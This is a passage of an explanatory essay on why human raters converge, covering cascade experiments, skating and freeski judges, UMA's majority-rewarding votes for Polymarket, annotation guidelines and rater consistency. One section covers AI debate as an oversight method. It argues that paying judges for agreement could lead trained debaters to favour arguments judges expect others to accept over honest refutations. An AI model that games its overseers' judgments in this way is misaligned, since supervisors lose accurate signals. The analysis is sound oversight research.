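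In the Zurich experiment, the students' first estimates, made before they had seen any other answers, were closer together in the conditions where the group would later share its answers. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have felt uneasy about giving an answer far from everybody else's. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference came mainly from the questions about crime and the researchers had not set out to test it. If their explanation is right, though, students were adjusting to answers they could not yet see, even though they had a financial reason not to.

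Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, separated the effect of learning from others from the effect of pay by testing three pay rules in an experiment much like Anderson and Holt's. When people earned money for their own correct guesses, cascades formed as before. Far fewer formed when everyone's pay depended on whether the majority was right. This makes sense, because a person who reports her own signal gives the people after her something to learn from, and under this rule she shares in the benefit. When people earned more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, substantial cascades formed again.

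Cascades formed both when people were paid for accuracy and when they were paid for agreement, so a manager who sees raters following one another can't conclude that they care only about matching. The second rule is more useful in practice. A company could base a bonus on how often a team's majority is right on gold questions, which would give each rater a reason to report her own impression.

Drehmann and colleagues also paid some participants for making the same choice as others in their group. Choosing the successful investment earned 10 points, and each other group member who made the same choice added 0.4 points in some groups and 1 point in others. With 19 other members at 1 point each, agreement could earn up to 19 points, nearly twice as much as being right. In theory, this game has several equilibria. Everyone might copy the first person, or everyone might choose the same investment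 whatever their tips, which is called an uninformative equilibrium. Everyone after the first person might also do the opposite of what that person did.

In the treatments where other people's choices affected pay, participants mostly responded to the choices already made and took little account of what later people would do. This suggests that a matching bonus affects raters most directly when they can see earlier answers. Raters who can't see any have to predict what others will say, which is harder.

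Bikhchandani and colleagues also note that a cascade based on learning can collapse when a little new evidence arrives, while conformity based on rewards or penalties tends to become firmer the longer it lasts. A company could therefore find out why its raters agree by privately showing one of them clear evidence that the popular answer is wrong. She should switch if she was following the others in order to learn, but she has no reason to if she wants the matching bonus, because her colleagues haven't seen the evidence. The company would have to keep the evidence private, since after a public announcement all the raters would know which answer the others were likely to choose next.

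### What raters can see at work

Herding can happen only if raters learn other raters' answers. The most obvious way is through a screen that shows earlier ratings, one by one or as an average. Raters can also share their answers in a chat channel or in a meeting to settle disagreements.

Prefilled answers may have an even stronger effect. Correcting an answer that a colleague or an AI model has already entered takes more work than accepting it, so laziness and deference both lead raters to accept it. A rater may also assume that someone has checked the prefilled answer, when several people in a row have accepted it on the same assumption. This works like a cascade, except that these raters may never have formed an impression of their own.

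Discussion is harder to judge. It lets raters share reasons that others can check, such as "the second answer gets the date wrong", but it also shows them who is speaking. In one version of their experiment, Drehmann and colleagues told participants how much each earlier person had earned in previous, unrelated rounds. In theory this should have made no difference, but people tended to follow whoever had earned the most. High earners were right more often on average, so following them was reasonable. Raters who defer to a senior colleague may likewise do well as long as she is right, but they will all repeat her mistakes.

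The Zurich experiment shows what a company would have to do to keep raters' answers independent. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, typed answers privately and could not communicate with the others. Online raters already work apart, so a company can achieve most of this independence by hiding earlier answers and not pre-filling the form. If it also wants the benefits of discussion, it can record each rater's answer before the discussion starts and keep it alongside the later one.

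Of the experiments above, the comment experiment is the most similar to showing raters earlier labels, because its participants saw a real rating before giving their own. But they were unpaid volunteers who could choose whether to vote. Paid raters with careful instructions might give less weight to an earlier label, while raters who expect a reviewer to check their work might give it more.

A company could measure how much earlier answers influence its own raters by planting false labels on a random sample of gold questions. The effect would be the share of raters who give the wrong answer after seeing it as a label, minus the share who give it without seeing the label. Hiding earlier answers would remove this influence, but raters could still report the answer they expected their colleagues to give.

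## Judges on panels and judges of AI debates

Judges in figure skating and gymnastics do a job much like a rater's. They watch a performance, turn their impression into a score, and may face consequences later if that score is far from the other judges'. The scores are also public, so researchers can study experienced professionals under this pressure, which they can rarely do with raters.

### Skating judges who stay close to the panel

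Cheng and Gonzalez write in *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating* that skating judges who often gave outlying scores risked losing future assignments. In *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation*, Lee (2008) used scores from the World Figure Skating Championships between 2001 and 2003 to test whether judges responded to that risk.

Lee followed individual judges from one score to the next and found that those who strayed from the panel on one skater moved closer to it on the next, as though each were aiming for a certain level of agreement over the competition. Judges who only report what they see would have no reason to adjust in this way. High agreement alone would have proved little, because judges who watch the same fall will all mark it down.

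Shared perception can't easily explain that pattern, but learning might. A judge whose scores have just been far from the panel's may conclude that she is being too harsh and correct herself in good faith. *Extreme Sports Evaluation* (Lee 2004), an early version of the study, includes a second test that helps distinguish learning from concern for reputation. In 2003 skating officials made judges' scores anonymous and began selecting judges at random. The reform changed what a judge risked by standing out, but not what she could see on the ice. Lee found that the spread of scores differed between the two systems. This suggests that reputation mattered, although a single reform is weak evidence for a general rule, and skating changed in other ways in those years.

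The early version estimated that agreement came with a loss of at least 14% of the information in the scores. Agreement can rise while information falls. Suppose a skater's performance deserves 84, but everyone expects 90 because of her reputation. Honest judges give scores that average 84, with a standard deviation of 2. If each judge instead moves 30% of the way from their own impression toward 90, the standard deviation falls to 1.4, so the panel looks more reliable, but its average rises to 85.8. Lee concluded that agreement may be a poor test of whether an evaluation system works, which would be a problem for anyone who manages raters by their agreement scores.

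### Showing judges the other scores

In many sports, judges learn their colleagues' scores after each performance, before they rate the next. In *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*, Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006) tested experimentally whether this feedback makes judges conform. Field data had already suggested that it does. Cheng and Gonzalez describe an earlier study of synchronized swimming in which judges who knew the other judges' scores seemed to deviate less from the average later in the competition.

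In a later experiment, Boen's group randomly divided 23 certified Flemish gymnastics judges into panels of up to five and had every panel score the same 30 videotaped vaults, in two sets of 15. Some panels received feedback on the first set, some on the second, some on both and some on neither. Since everyone watched the same vaults, any consistent difference between conditions in how closely the panels agreed had to come from the feedback, not from shared perception.

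On the first 15 vaults, scores varied less within the panels that received feedback. Those panels still agreed more closely on the second set, even after the feedback had stopped. The researchers took this as a sign that judges had used their colleagues' scores to resolve their own uncertainty about the right mark. A judge who only wanted to avoid being seen to disagree could have stopped matching her colleagues once nobody was going to see her score.

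That reading is plausible, but the judges had also learned how their colleagues tended to judge, so they could have been guessing. The experiment can't show whether they had adopted the panel's standard or only memorized it. Either way, the effects of a few rounds of feedback continued after the feedback stopped. If a company lets new raters compare answers during training and then hides the answers, their ratings may still reflect the training group's habits. A sample of 23 judges is too small to establish how long such habits last.

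### Throwing out the highest and lowest scores

Some sports discourage outlying scores by trimming, which means dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied its introduction in freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow and judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run and every score counted. From then on, six or occasionally seven judges scored each run, and the official results showed the highest and lowest scores crossed out.

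The researchers were interested in judges who favored skiers from their own country. Suppose five judges give a run 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and the sixth, who comes from the skier's country, also thinks it deserves 82. If all six scores count, she can raise the result from 82 to 84.83 by giving 99. With trimming, the officials discard her 99 instead of the 84, so the 84 counts and the result rises only to 82.5. Everyone also sees her score crossed out.

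Krumer and colleagues used 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs to compare judges who scored the same run, allowing for how strict each judge usually was in each season.

| | All scores count | Extremes dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points for a compatriot, all runs | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| Extra points, men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 |
| Extra points, women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 |
| Compatriot judge gave the top score, men | 28.1% (20% expected) | 19.4% (16.7% expected) |
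| Compatriot judge gave the top score, women | 27.9% (20% expected) | 21.2% (16.7% expected) |

The estimated favoritism fell by 66% overall. Adding a sixth judge could alone account for a fall of at most 20%. But the estimate is too noisy for the overall change to be statistically significant. The change was significant in the men's finals, but there was almost none in the women's finals. Officials also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between scores soon after the new rule, so trimming may not account for the whole fall.

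Judges' scores did not bunch together after trimming was introduced, as they should have if judges had begun guessing at the middle of the panel. In men's runs with a compatriot on the panel, the average spread within a run was 2.01 points before the change and 2.07 after it, and the spread barely changed in the women's events. So a mild penalty for standing out may have restrained judges with a reason to distort their scores, without pushing the others toward a common score. The penalty was mild in that a trimmed freeski judge loses only her influence on that run, whereas Lee's skating judges faced a threat to their careers. Krumer and colleagues think freeski judges who are frequent outliers could suffer professionally too, but that was presumably as true before the rule as after it.

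### A court whose majority defines the truth

Sports judges are supposed to report what they saw, but UMA, a system that settles disputes over online bets, openly rewards its voters for siding with the majority. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, where people bet on questions such as who will win an election. Once a question seems settled, anyone can put up a deposit and propose an outcome. If nobody challenges the proposal in time, it stands. A challenge can send the question to a vote among people who hold UMA's digital token.

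UMA's *FAQs* explain that token holders vote in proportion to the tokens they lock up as a stake. They have 24 hours to submit a secret vote and another 24 to reveal it. An answer wins if it has the support of 65% of the staked tokens. If none does, the vote moves to another round. Anyone who voted for a losing answer loses 0.1% of their stake to those who voted for the winner. Holders who miss a vote lose the same percentage, so an unsure voter can't avoid the penalty by abstaining.

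If a voter with $10,000 staked believes the right answer is "Yes" but sees a 90% chance that "No" will win, she expects to lose $9 by voting "Yes" and $1 by voting "No". Misreporting therefore saves her $8, even before she collects a share of other people's penalties. The stake also earns around 17% a year, or $1,700, so she could easily afford to be honest once. Across a thousand votes, though, someone who is on the losing side one time in ten loses almost a tenth of her stake. Disputes are frequent enough for this to matter. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket questions went to arbitration in the first four and a half months of 2026.

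UMA's FAQs explain that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority" and that, because they can't see one another's votes, they choose the answer they expect others to converge on. Although voters can't copy hidden votes, they can read and post arguments in a public chat channel before voting, which gives them a good idea of which way the others are leaning. In votes about UMA's own management, voters aren't penalized for being in the minority, so that they can vote according to their personal opinions. By making this exception, UMA acknowledges that the penalty discourages people from voting according to their personal opinions elsewhere.

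UMA's designers rely on the truth being the focal point. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets that run without a central operator, says this often works but calls it a Keynesian beauty contest. Voters may be afraid to support the truth if large token holders appear to back something else. When the survey appeared, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the 13 largest together had enough to decide any question.

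In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify a deeper problem, which is that the system treats the winning vote as the correct answer. A company that measures raters only by agreement has the same problem. If the majority is wrong, both penalize the people who were right, and nothing in the records will show the mistake.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

One of the most heavily traded disputes of 2025 was over a Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit between May 22 and June 30. On June 24 he went to a NATO summit in a black blazer, a collared shirt and matching or nearly matching trousers. Most news outlets that covered it called this a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, and one member of the UMA community pointed out that under the rules, the answer depended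 on what the media believed, not what voters believed.

Others replied that the jacket was unusual and that he wore no tie. They also had a precedent, since UMA had ruled that a similar outfit he wore in May was not a suit. UMA's voters settled on "No". By then people had traded $242 million on the question, as The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports, while all of UMA's tokens were worth about $95 million.

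During the dispute, several people told DL News that UMA's penalties encourage token holders to vote as they expect others to. DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* also describes a screenshot in which a token holder admitted voting against their own view of how a market should have been settled. In 26 of the previous 30 disputes, the winning answer had received at least 95% of the votes.

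UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, replied that "the game theory of the system encourages participants to vote their own beliefs". He also argued that voters want their tokens to keep their value, which depends on people trusting the rulings. The first claim holds only for a voter who expects most of the others to share her belief, the same condition that applied to raters paid for a match. The second describes an interest that voters share, but a small holder's vote has almost no effect on the ruling or the token's price, while she bears her full penalty herself. A holder with a tenth of the votes has more reason to consider the system's reputation.

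None of this proves that the suit ruling was a guess about how others would vote. An earlier ruling is an obvious guide for someone trying to match other voters, but an honest voter may also think that similar outfits should receive similar rulings. The screenshot is better evidence, because it shows a person reporting something other than their own assessment, but it's one person and DL News doesn't identify the market. The 95% majorities are the weakest evidence of the three. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because somebody had proposed an outcome too early, and honest voters should agree almost unanimously when, for example, a football match hasn't finished.

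Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, provide a rough outside check on UMA's rulings. They gave AI models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and told them to search the web only for information available before UMA ruled. The best-performing model, DeepSeek V3.1, gave the same answer as UMA in 89.58% of cases. This suggests that most rulings followed from the public evidence, though the models may also have found online predictions of the vote. A search for guessing would focus on the remaining tenth of cases, where the model and UMA gave different answers.

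A dispute from March 2025 is a clearer case of a wrong answer, though not of guessing. Polymarket had asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two countries had not signed a deal, but the vote went to "Yes". The man who proposed that outcome defended it to DL News by saying that the US Treasury secretary had announced a deal on television. A $200,000 bet on "Yes" had reportedly come from the same wallet as the proposal.

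The main rival explanation for UMA's disputed rulings is that voters had bet on the outcome. Chepkova describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a bet on the question they were deciding. A voter with a large bet may care what the majority thinks only if it could make them lose the bet. Raters seldom have a comparable stake in which model output wins, so UMA's worst rulings may be a poor guide to rating work, even though its penalty is a very close parallel.

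UMA could separate the two motives by letting a random sample of voters without bets vote on the same disputes with no penalty for dissent. If more of them chose the losing answer, the penalty would be the likely reason. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong put up a deposit and appeal to a trusted reviewer. Voters who backed a clearly false answer would then lose their stake. Even occasional appeals would give voters a reason to consider what a careful outsider would conclude, as well as how others will vote.

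### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too difficult for a person to answer alone. Two AI models give competing answers to a question and take turns criticizing each other. A human judge then decides which model gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

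"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The disagreement now depends on whether the passport can arrive in time, so the judge can settle that one point instead of comparing every possible destination.

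The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If a false answer depends on a long chain of steps, the honest debater can point out the faulty one, and the judge needs to check only that step. In an early test, Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge. Given only six pixels of a handwritten digit, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one of them arguing for the right digit, accuracy rose to 88.9%. Because the judge was a classifier, the test didn't show whether people would do as well, or whether wanting to impress colleagues would affect their judgments.

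Parrish and colleagues found in two experiments in 2022 that short exchanges of arguments did not help people answer difficult questions about texts they couldn't read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Two people who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, supporting their claims with short quotations. A judge who had not read the story could question them over several rounds and then gave a probability for each answer. The researchers scored her on the probability she had assigned to the right answer.

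Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, the comparison condition, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. This is a demanding comparison because the consultancy judges could also ask questions and knew that the expert might be misleading them.

Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were 88% accurate when they had a debate and 60% accurate when they had neither the story nor any arguments. They became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which supports the idea that skill helps the honest side more.

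Both experiments used questions from a reading test with known answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already had opinions on the subject. They asked people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall compared with a single AI adviser, but it helped the skeptics less than the people with mainstream views.

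These judges decided alone, and the researchers compared each verdict with an answer they already had, so a judge gained nothing by predicting what another judge would say. The experiments therefore test whether debate helps an honest judge find the truth, not whether judges guess each other's answers.

### When there is no answer key

Debate is meant for questions that nobody has the answer to yet. A company using it for such questions could not score judges against an answer key, and the obvious substitute would be to score them on how often they agree with one another.

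Suppose a judge notices that one debater has exposed a subtle flaw in the other's argument, but expects only 35% of the other judges to have followed the point. If her pay depends on matching their votes, she has a reason to vote for the wrong side, even though the debate has shown her which side is right. She is in the same position as the rater who saw harm that most of her peers would miss.

Scoring judges by agreement also misidentifies the good ones. If two judges are each right 84% of the time, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 27% of debates. Each judge is right in half of those disagreements but loses the point anyway. In practice their mistakes would probably coincide more often, since both have heard the same misleading argument. They would then disagree less, but more of their agreement would be on wrong answers.

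The debaters would adapt as well, because they learn from the verdicts. If three judges in ten can follow a refutation, the honest debater is rewarded for making it when those three vote accordingly, but not when they vote with the expected majority. In the second case, training will favor arguments that judges expect other judges to accept. A debater that needs every judge to follow its refutation does have a strong reason to explain the flaw more simply, which would help honest judges too. But some flaws can't be explained simply, and debate is supposed to be most useful for those.

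Competitive debating among students comes close to this arrangement. At the world universities championship, a panel of judges discusses each debate, tries to agree on a ranking of the teams, and votes if it can't. The chair typically grades the other judges, and organizers use such grades to choose judges for later rounds. A junior judge who hopes to reach the final therefore has a reason to agree with the chair. The judging guidelines also ask judges to decide as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would, so they have to imagine someone else's reaction. Published results give only the panel's final ranking, so readers can't tell from them whether a junior judge was persuaded or gave way. To find out, organizers would need to record each judge's ranking before the discussion and compare it with the one she supported at the end.

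A company running AI debates could base judges' pay on their answers to gold questions mixed in with the rest. But judges may easily spot the gold questions if they come from reading tests and the others come from the frontier of some science. It would be better to use questions that are open when the judges vote but will be answered within weeks, such as whether an experiment will replicate or whether a proposed proof will pass a computer check, and to pay the judges once the results are in.

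## The same comments labeled under two kinds of instruction

Many raters work from a rulebook. Researchers can find out how much of the raters' agreement comes from the rules by keeping the items the same and changing the instructions.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own beliefs, which suits a developer who wants to know how opinion varies. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to set their beliefs aside and apply a given rule, which suits a developer who wants a model to apply one standard consistently. The paper criticizes dataset builders for rarely choosing clearly between the two.

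### What a detailed rule does to agreement

Röttger and colleagues hired 60 crowd workers in the UK to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The workers were split into three groups, each with ten men and ten women. All the tweets were contentious, since three raters had labeled them for an older dataset and split two to one on each one.

| Group of 20 | Question | Further guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
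|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Try to ignore whether other people would find it hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rule | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Full written criteria; try to ignore your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | It must be abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

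The group with the detailed rule agreed far more than the others. Their high kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows that they largely picked out the same tweets as hateful, rather than giving nearly every tweet the same label.

Guessing what other raters would say is a poor explanation for this agreement. The raters earned at least £16 an hour, and the paper mentions no reward for matching. The third group is stronger evidence against guessing. Its members also judged the tweets against someone else's standard and had just as much reason to wonder what others would say, but they agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions. The main thing they lacked was the detailed text, so the text probably produced the agreement.

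These figures don't show whether the majority in each group reached the same verdicts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that changing the question can change the verdicts too. They made up four simple codes, for office clothing, school meals, apartment dogs and online comments, each banning three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some raters only reported which features an item had, while others read the code and judged whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, with 20 raters per item in each condition.

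People who judged the code directly found fewer violations than the other method produced, although both methods would give the same results if raters applied the codes mechanically. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. It remained when the researchers told the first group what the features were for, for example that the clothes had to suit an office or school. So raters may be lenient when they know they are accusing someone of breaking a rule, even if the rule is clear and they aren't thinking about other raters.

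### When the rule is vague

Many real rules are closer to the short definition than to the detailed criteria. An appendix to *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* reviews 11 datasets of abusive language. Raters for one dataset had 11 criteria for hate speech, but one of these, whether a tweet "uses a problematic hashtag", doesn't explain what makes a hashtag problematic. A rater can decide for herself, or she can guess what the rule's author or other raters would say.

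Raters who try to work out what someone else means can reach different conclusions when no answer stands out and no reviewer gives them feedback. This may have happened in the short-definition group.

Customers often expect raters to make this inference. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) compares raters to a search engine that receives the query "apple" and must work out whether the user means the fruit or the company. Customers typically score raters on how well their labels match what the customer had in mind, even if the instructions were incomplete or unclear. A rater who reads the instructions sensibly but differently from the customer gets a lower score, and so has a reason to think about the customer's opinion next time.

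Asking for personal opinions may not remove the problem. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a toxicity dataset whose creators deliberately left "toxicity" open to interpretation. They told raters that they expected varied readings and wanted each person's own best judgment, and they paid well. They still thought some raters would inevitably give quick answers based on what "they think we want", but they had not measured this.

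Anthropic took a similarly open approach in 2022. According to Coyne, it mostly let its crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, whereas OpenAI screened its labelers partly on agreement. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, give an agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's data, while OpenAI reported 73% for InstructGPT. Screening for agreement may explain some of the gap, but the companies' tasks and workers also differed, and Broukhim and colleagues warn against comparing such percentages directly.

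In annotation companies, the person who writes a rule may be several steps away from the person who applies it. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study based on fieldwork and interviews, describes a Bulgarian firm whose workers outlined and labeled damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client. The client sent written step-by-step instructions, which the firm's founder explained in English and a colleague translated for workers more comfortable in Arabic. Only the founder could say anything about what the client was building, and her idea of it was vague. She also did the final quality check, so a worker unsure about a scratch had good reason to ask what the founder thought the client wanted.

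Instructions can also change during a project. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) draws on 160 hours of observation at two annotation centers, where managers held regular briefings to pass on clients' new instructions and priorities. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project with two groups of professional raters. Seven worked for the company that designed the task and got immediate, personal answers to their questions. The other 40 worked for an outside firm, where an intermediary received the designers' answers in batches and decided how to pass them on.

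These studies show why raters have to infer what a client wants, but they don't measure how often raters give up their own judgment to do so. They also suggest that agreement can be misleading for another reason, because an intermediary who misunderstands the client can pass the same mistake to a whole team. A company could detect this by giving the same items to teams with different leaders.

A study could ask raters to record which guideline they used for each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two raters both mark a comment as hateful but cite different guidelines, their agreement is weaker than it looks. If raters can't find a guideline that fits, the guidelines have a gap, and the raters probably relied on their own opinion or a guess about someone else's.

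### What disagreement consists of

A developer who sees raters disagree usually assumes either that somebody made a mistake or that people have different values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that there is a more basic question, which is whether the raters had any preference to report. They sort ratings into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Typical sign |
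|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Very different ratings of the same item on different occasions |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Different ratings when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the item or the task | A high rating for an obvious failure |
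| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view | Similar ratings across occasions and wordings |

A developer can test a rater's consistency by showing the same item again, rewording it, swapping the order of two responses, or comparing the rater's positions on related items. None of these tests can detect raters who each interpret the question consistently but differently from one another. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass.

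Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for repeated items in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of their own conversations with AI models. They found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same response differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so other researchers might sort the cases differently. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, the counts don't show how common each type is overall.

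They then turned to a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100, according to their own values. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, a rater gave one version 100 and the other 0. But raters on average scored one version 15 points higher than the other, so they may have seen a real difference that the researchers did not.

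In the paper's abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. The details in their appendix support smaller effects. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

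A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores for requests on one theme are no more alike than their scores for requests picked at random. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half that difference.

To produce the majority labels, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, removing the inconsistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 labels (about 11%), and removing the consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these, 28 out of 150.

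The ratio may also penalize careful raters. Li and colleagues included requests ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, so a careful rater should score a mild request and a severe one on the same theme differently. A rater who scores every request about children near 100 will look more consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

Some of the disagreement in these ratings reflects who the raters are. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm scores, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. But personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while the content of the requests explained about 27%. Much of the remaining variation could come from unstable judgment or from values that the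 survey didn't capture.

### How often raters agree with themselves

How often people repeat their own ratings gives a rough idea of how much agreement private judgment can produce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the same comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

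This matters for agreement between raters, because people who judge independently can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. Suppose that each rater has some probability $p$ of choosing the first of two answers, and makes a fresh choice each time. Averaged over a large pool of raters,

$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with another rater} = 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

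where $\text{Var}(p)$ is how much the probability varies from rater to rater. A variance can't be negative, so agreement with oneself is always at least as high. For example, if half the raters choose the first answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time, a rater repeats her own choice 67% of the time on average and matches a randomly chosen colleague 62.5% of the time.

Suppose people who judge the same comparisons twice in private make the same choice 68% of the time, but a team of raters agrees on 90% of those comparisons. Private judgment can't explain agreement that high, so the raters must be following a shared rule, copying each other or guessing what the others will say. The repeat ratings have to come from people with no reason to match other raters, because a rater who always reports the expected answer will also give the same answer twice.

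The 68% is a rough benchmark. With 75 comparisons, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range is wider still because only ten people took part. Some of the changes may also have been from a preference to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Broukhim and colleagues list agreement rates between raters of 73–77% for summaries and 60% for music, along with Anthropic's 63%. None of these is far enough above 68% to be suspicious, especially as the tasks differ. The 93.7% in the hate speech experiment is well above 68%, but the detailed rule used there is a good explanation.

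Broukhim and colleagues also measured how little one person's rating reveals. They asked 94 people to rate pairs of AI answers, either as text or read aloud. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a single text rating had a reliability of 0.24, and the average of nine had a reliability of 0.74. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings, each with reliability $r$, gives the same result:

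$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r} = \frac{9 \times 0.24}{1 + 8 \times 0.24} \approx 0.74$$

The gain is real only if the nine raters judge independently.

### Dropping the items on which raters split

Developers can also raise agreement after the raters have finished by discarding the items that divided them. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests models that judge AI answers to questions about images. For part of the test, three experts judged which of two answers was better or whether they were about equal. The researchers dropped every item on which all three experts gave different verdicts or the majority called the answers equal.

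Rewriting the instructions had already improved agreement. In pilot studies, some experts had marked answers down over questions that the image couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Under new instructions to concentrate on major errors and omissions, unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. The filter only removed cases where the experts still disagreed, whereas the new instructions changed how they judged.

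Keeping only the items that raters agree on can produce high agreement even from random ratings. If three raters label 1,000 pairs by coin toss and the developer keeps only the unanimous ones, about 250 pairs will remain, with 100% agreement and a kappa of 1. The milder filter in Multimodal RewardBench would keep about half the items if each of the three experts picked one of the three verdicts at random.

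An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports what it threw out. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports removing 15% of samples because raters couldn't reach a consensus, and gives an agreement score of 0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. If that score covers only the remaining samples, it overstates how well the raters agreed on the task.

Agreement among one group of raters can also become the standard for the next. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had 15 to 20 people label a set of quotations, then used the labels that a large majority agreed on to check whether later raters understood the task, so any mistake the majority made became part of the check.

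There is a good case for filtering a benchmark that marks models right or wrong, because it would be unfair to mark a model down on a question that experts can't settle. Filtering can also correct mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept the human preferences that two reward models agreed with and reversed those that both rejected. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the unchanged labels and 92% of the reversed ones, which suggests that most of the reversed labels had been wrong before.

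The case for keeping disagreement is strongest where people hold different values. Li and colleagues argue that safety datasets contain too many clear-cut cases and too few ambiguous ones, where systems are most likely to fail. Dropping contested items worsens this imbalance and makes models look better than they are when tested on the remaining items. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), reward models trained on unanimous labels predicted 71–73% of the unanimous preferences in a test, but only 59–61% when the test used one randomly chosen rater's label for each item. *CharacterFlywheel* also found that conflicting labels could still help train a model to predict which replies users find engaging, but suggested that factual tasks might need stricter agreement.

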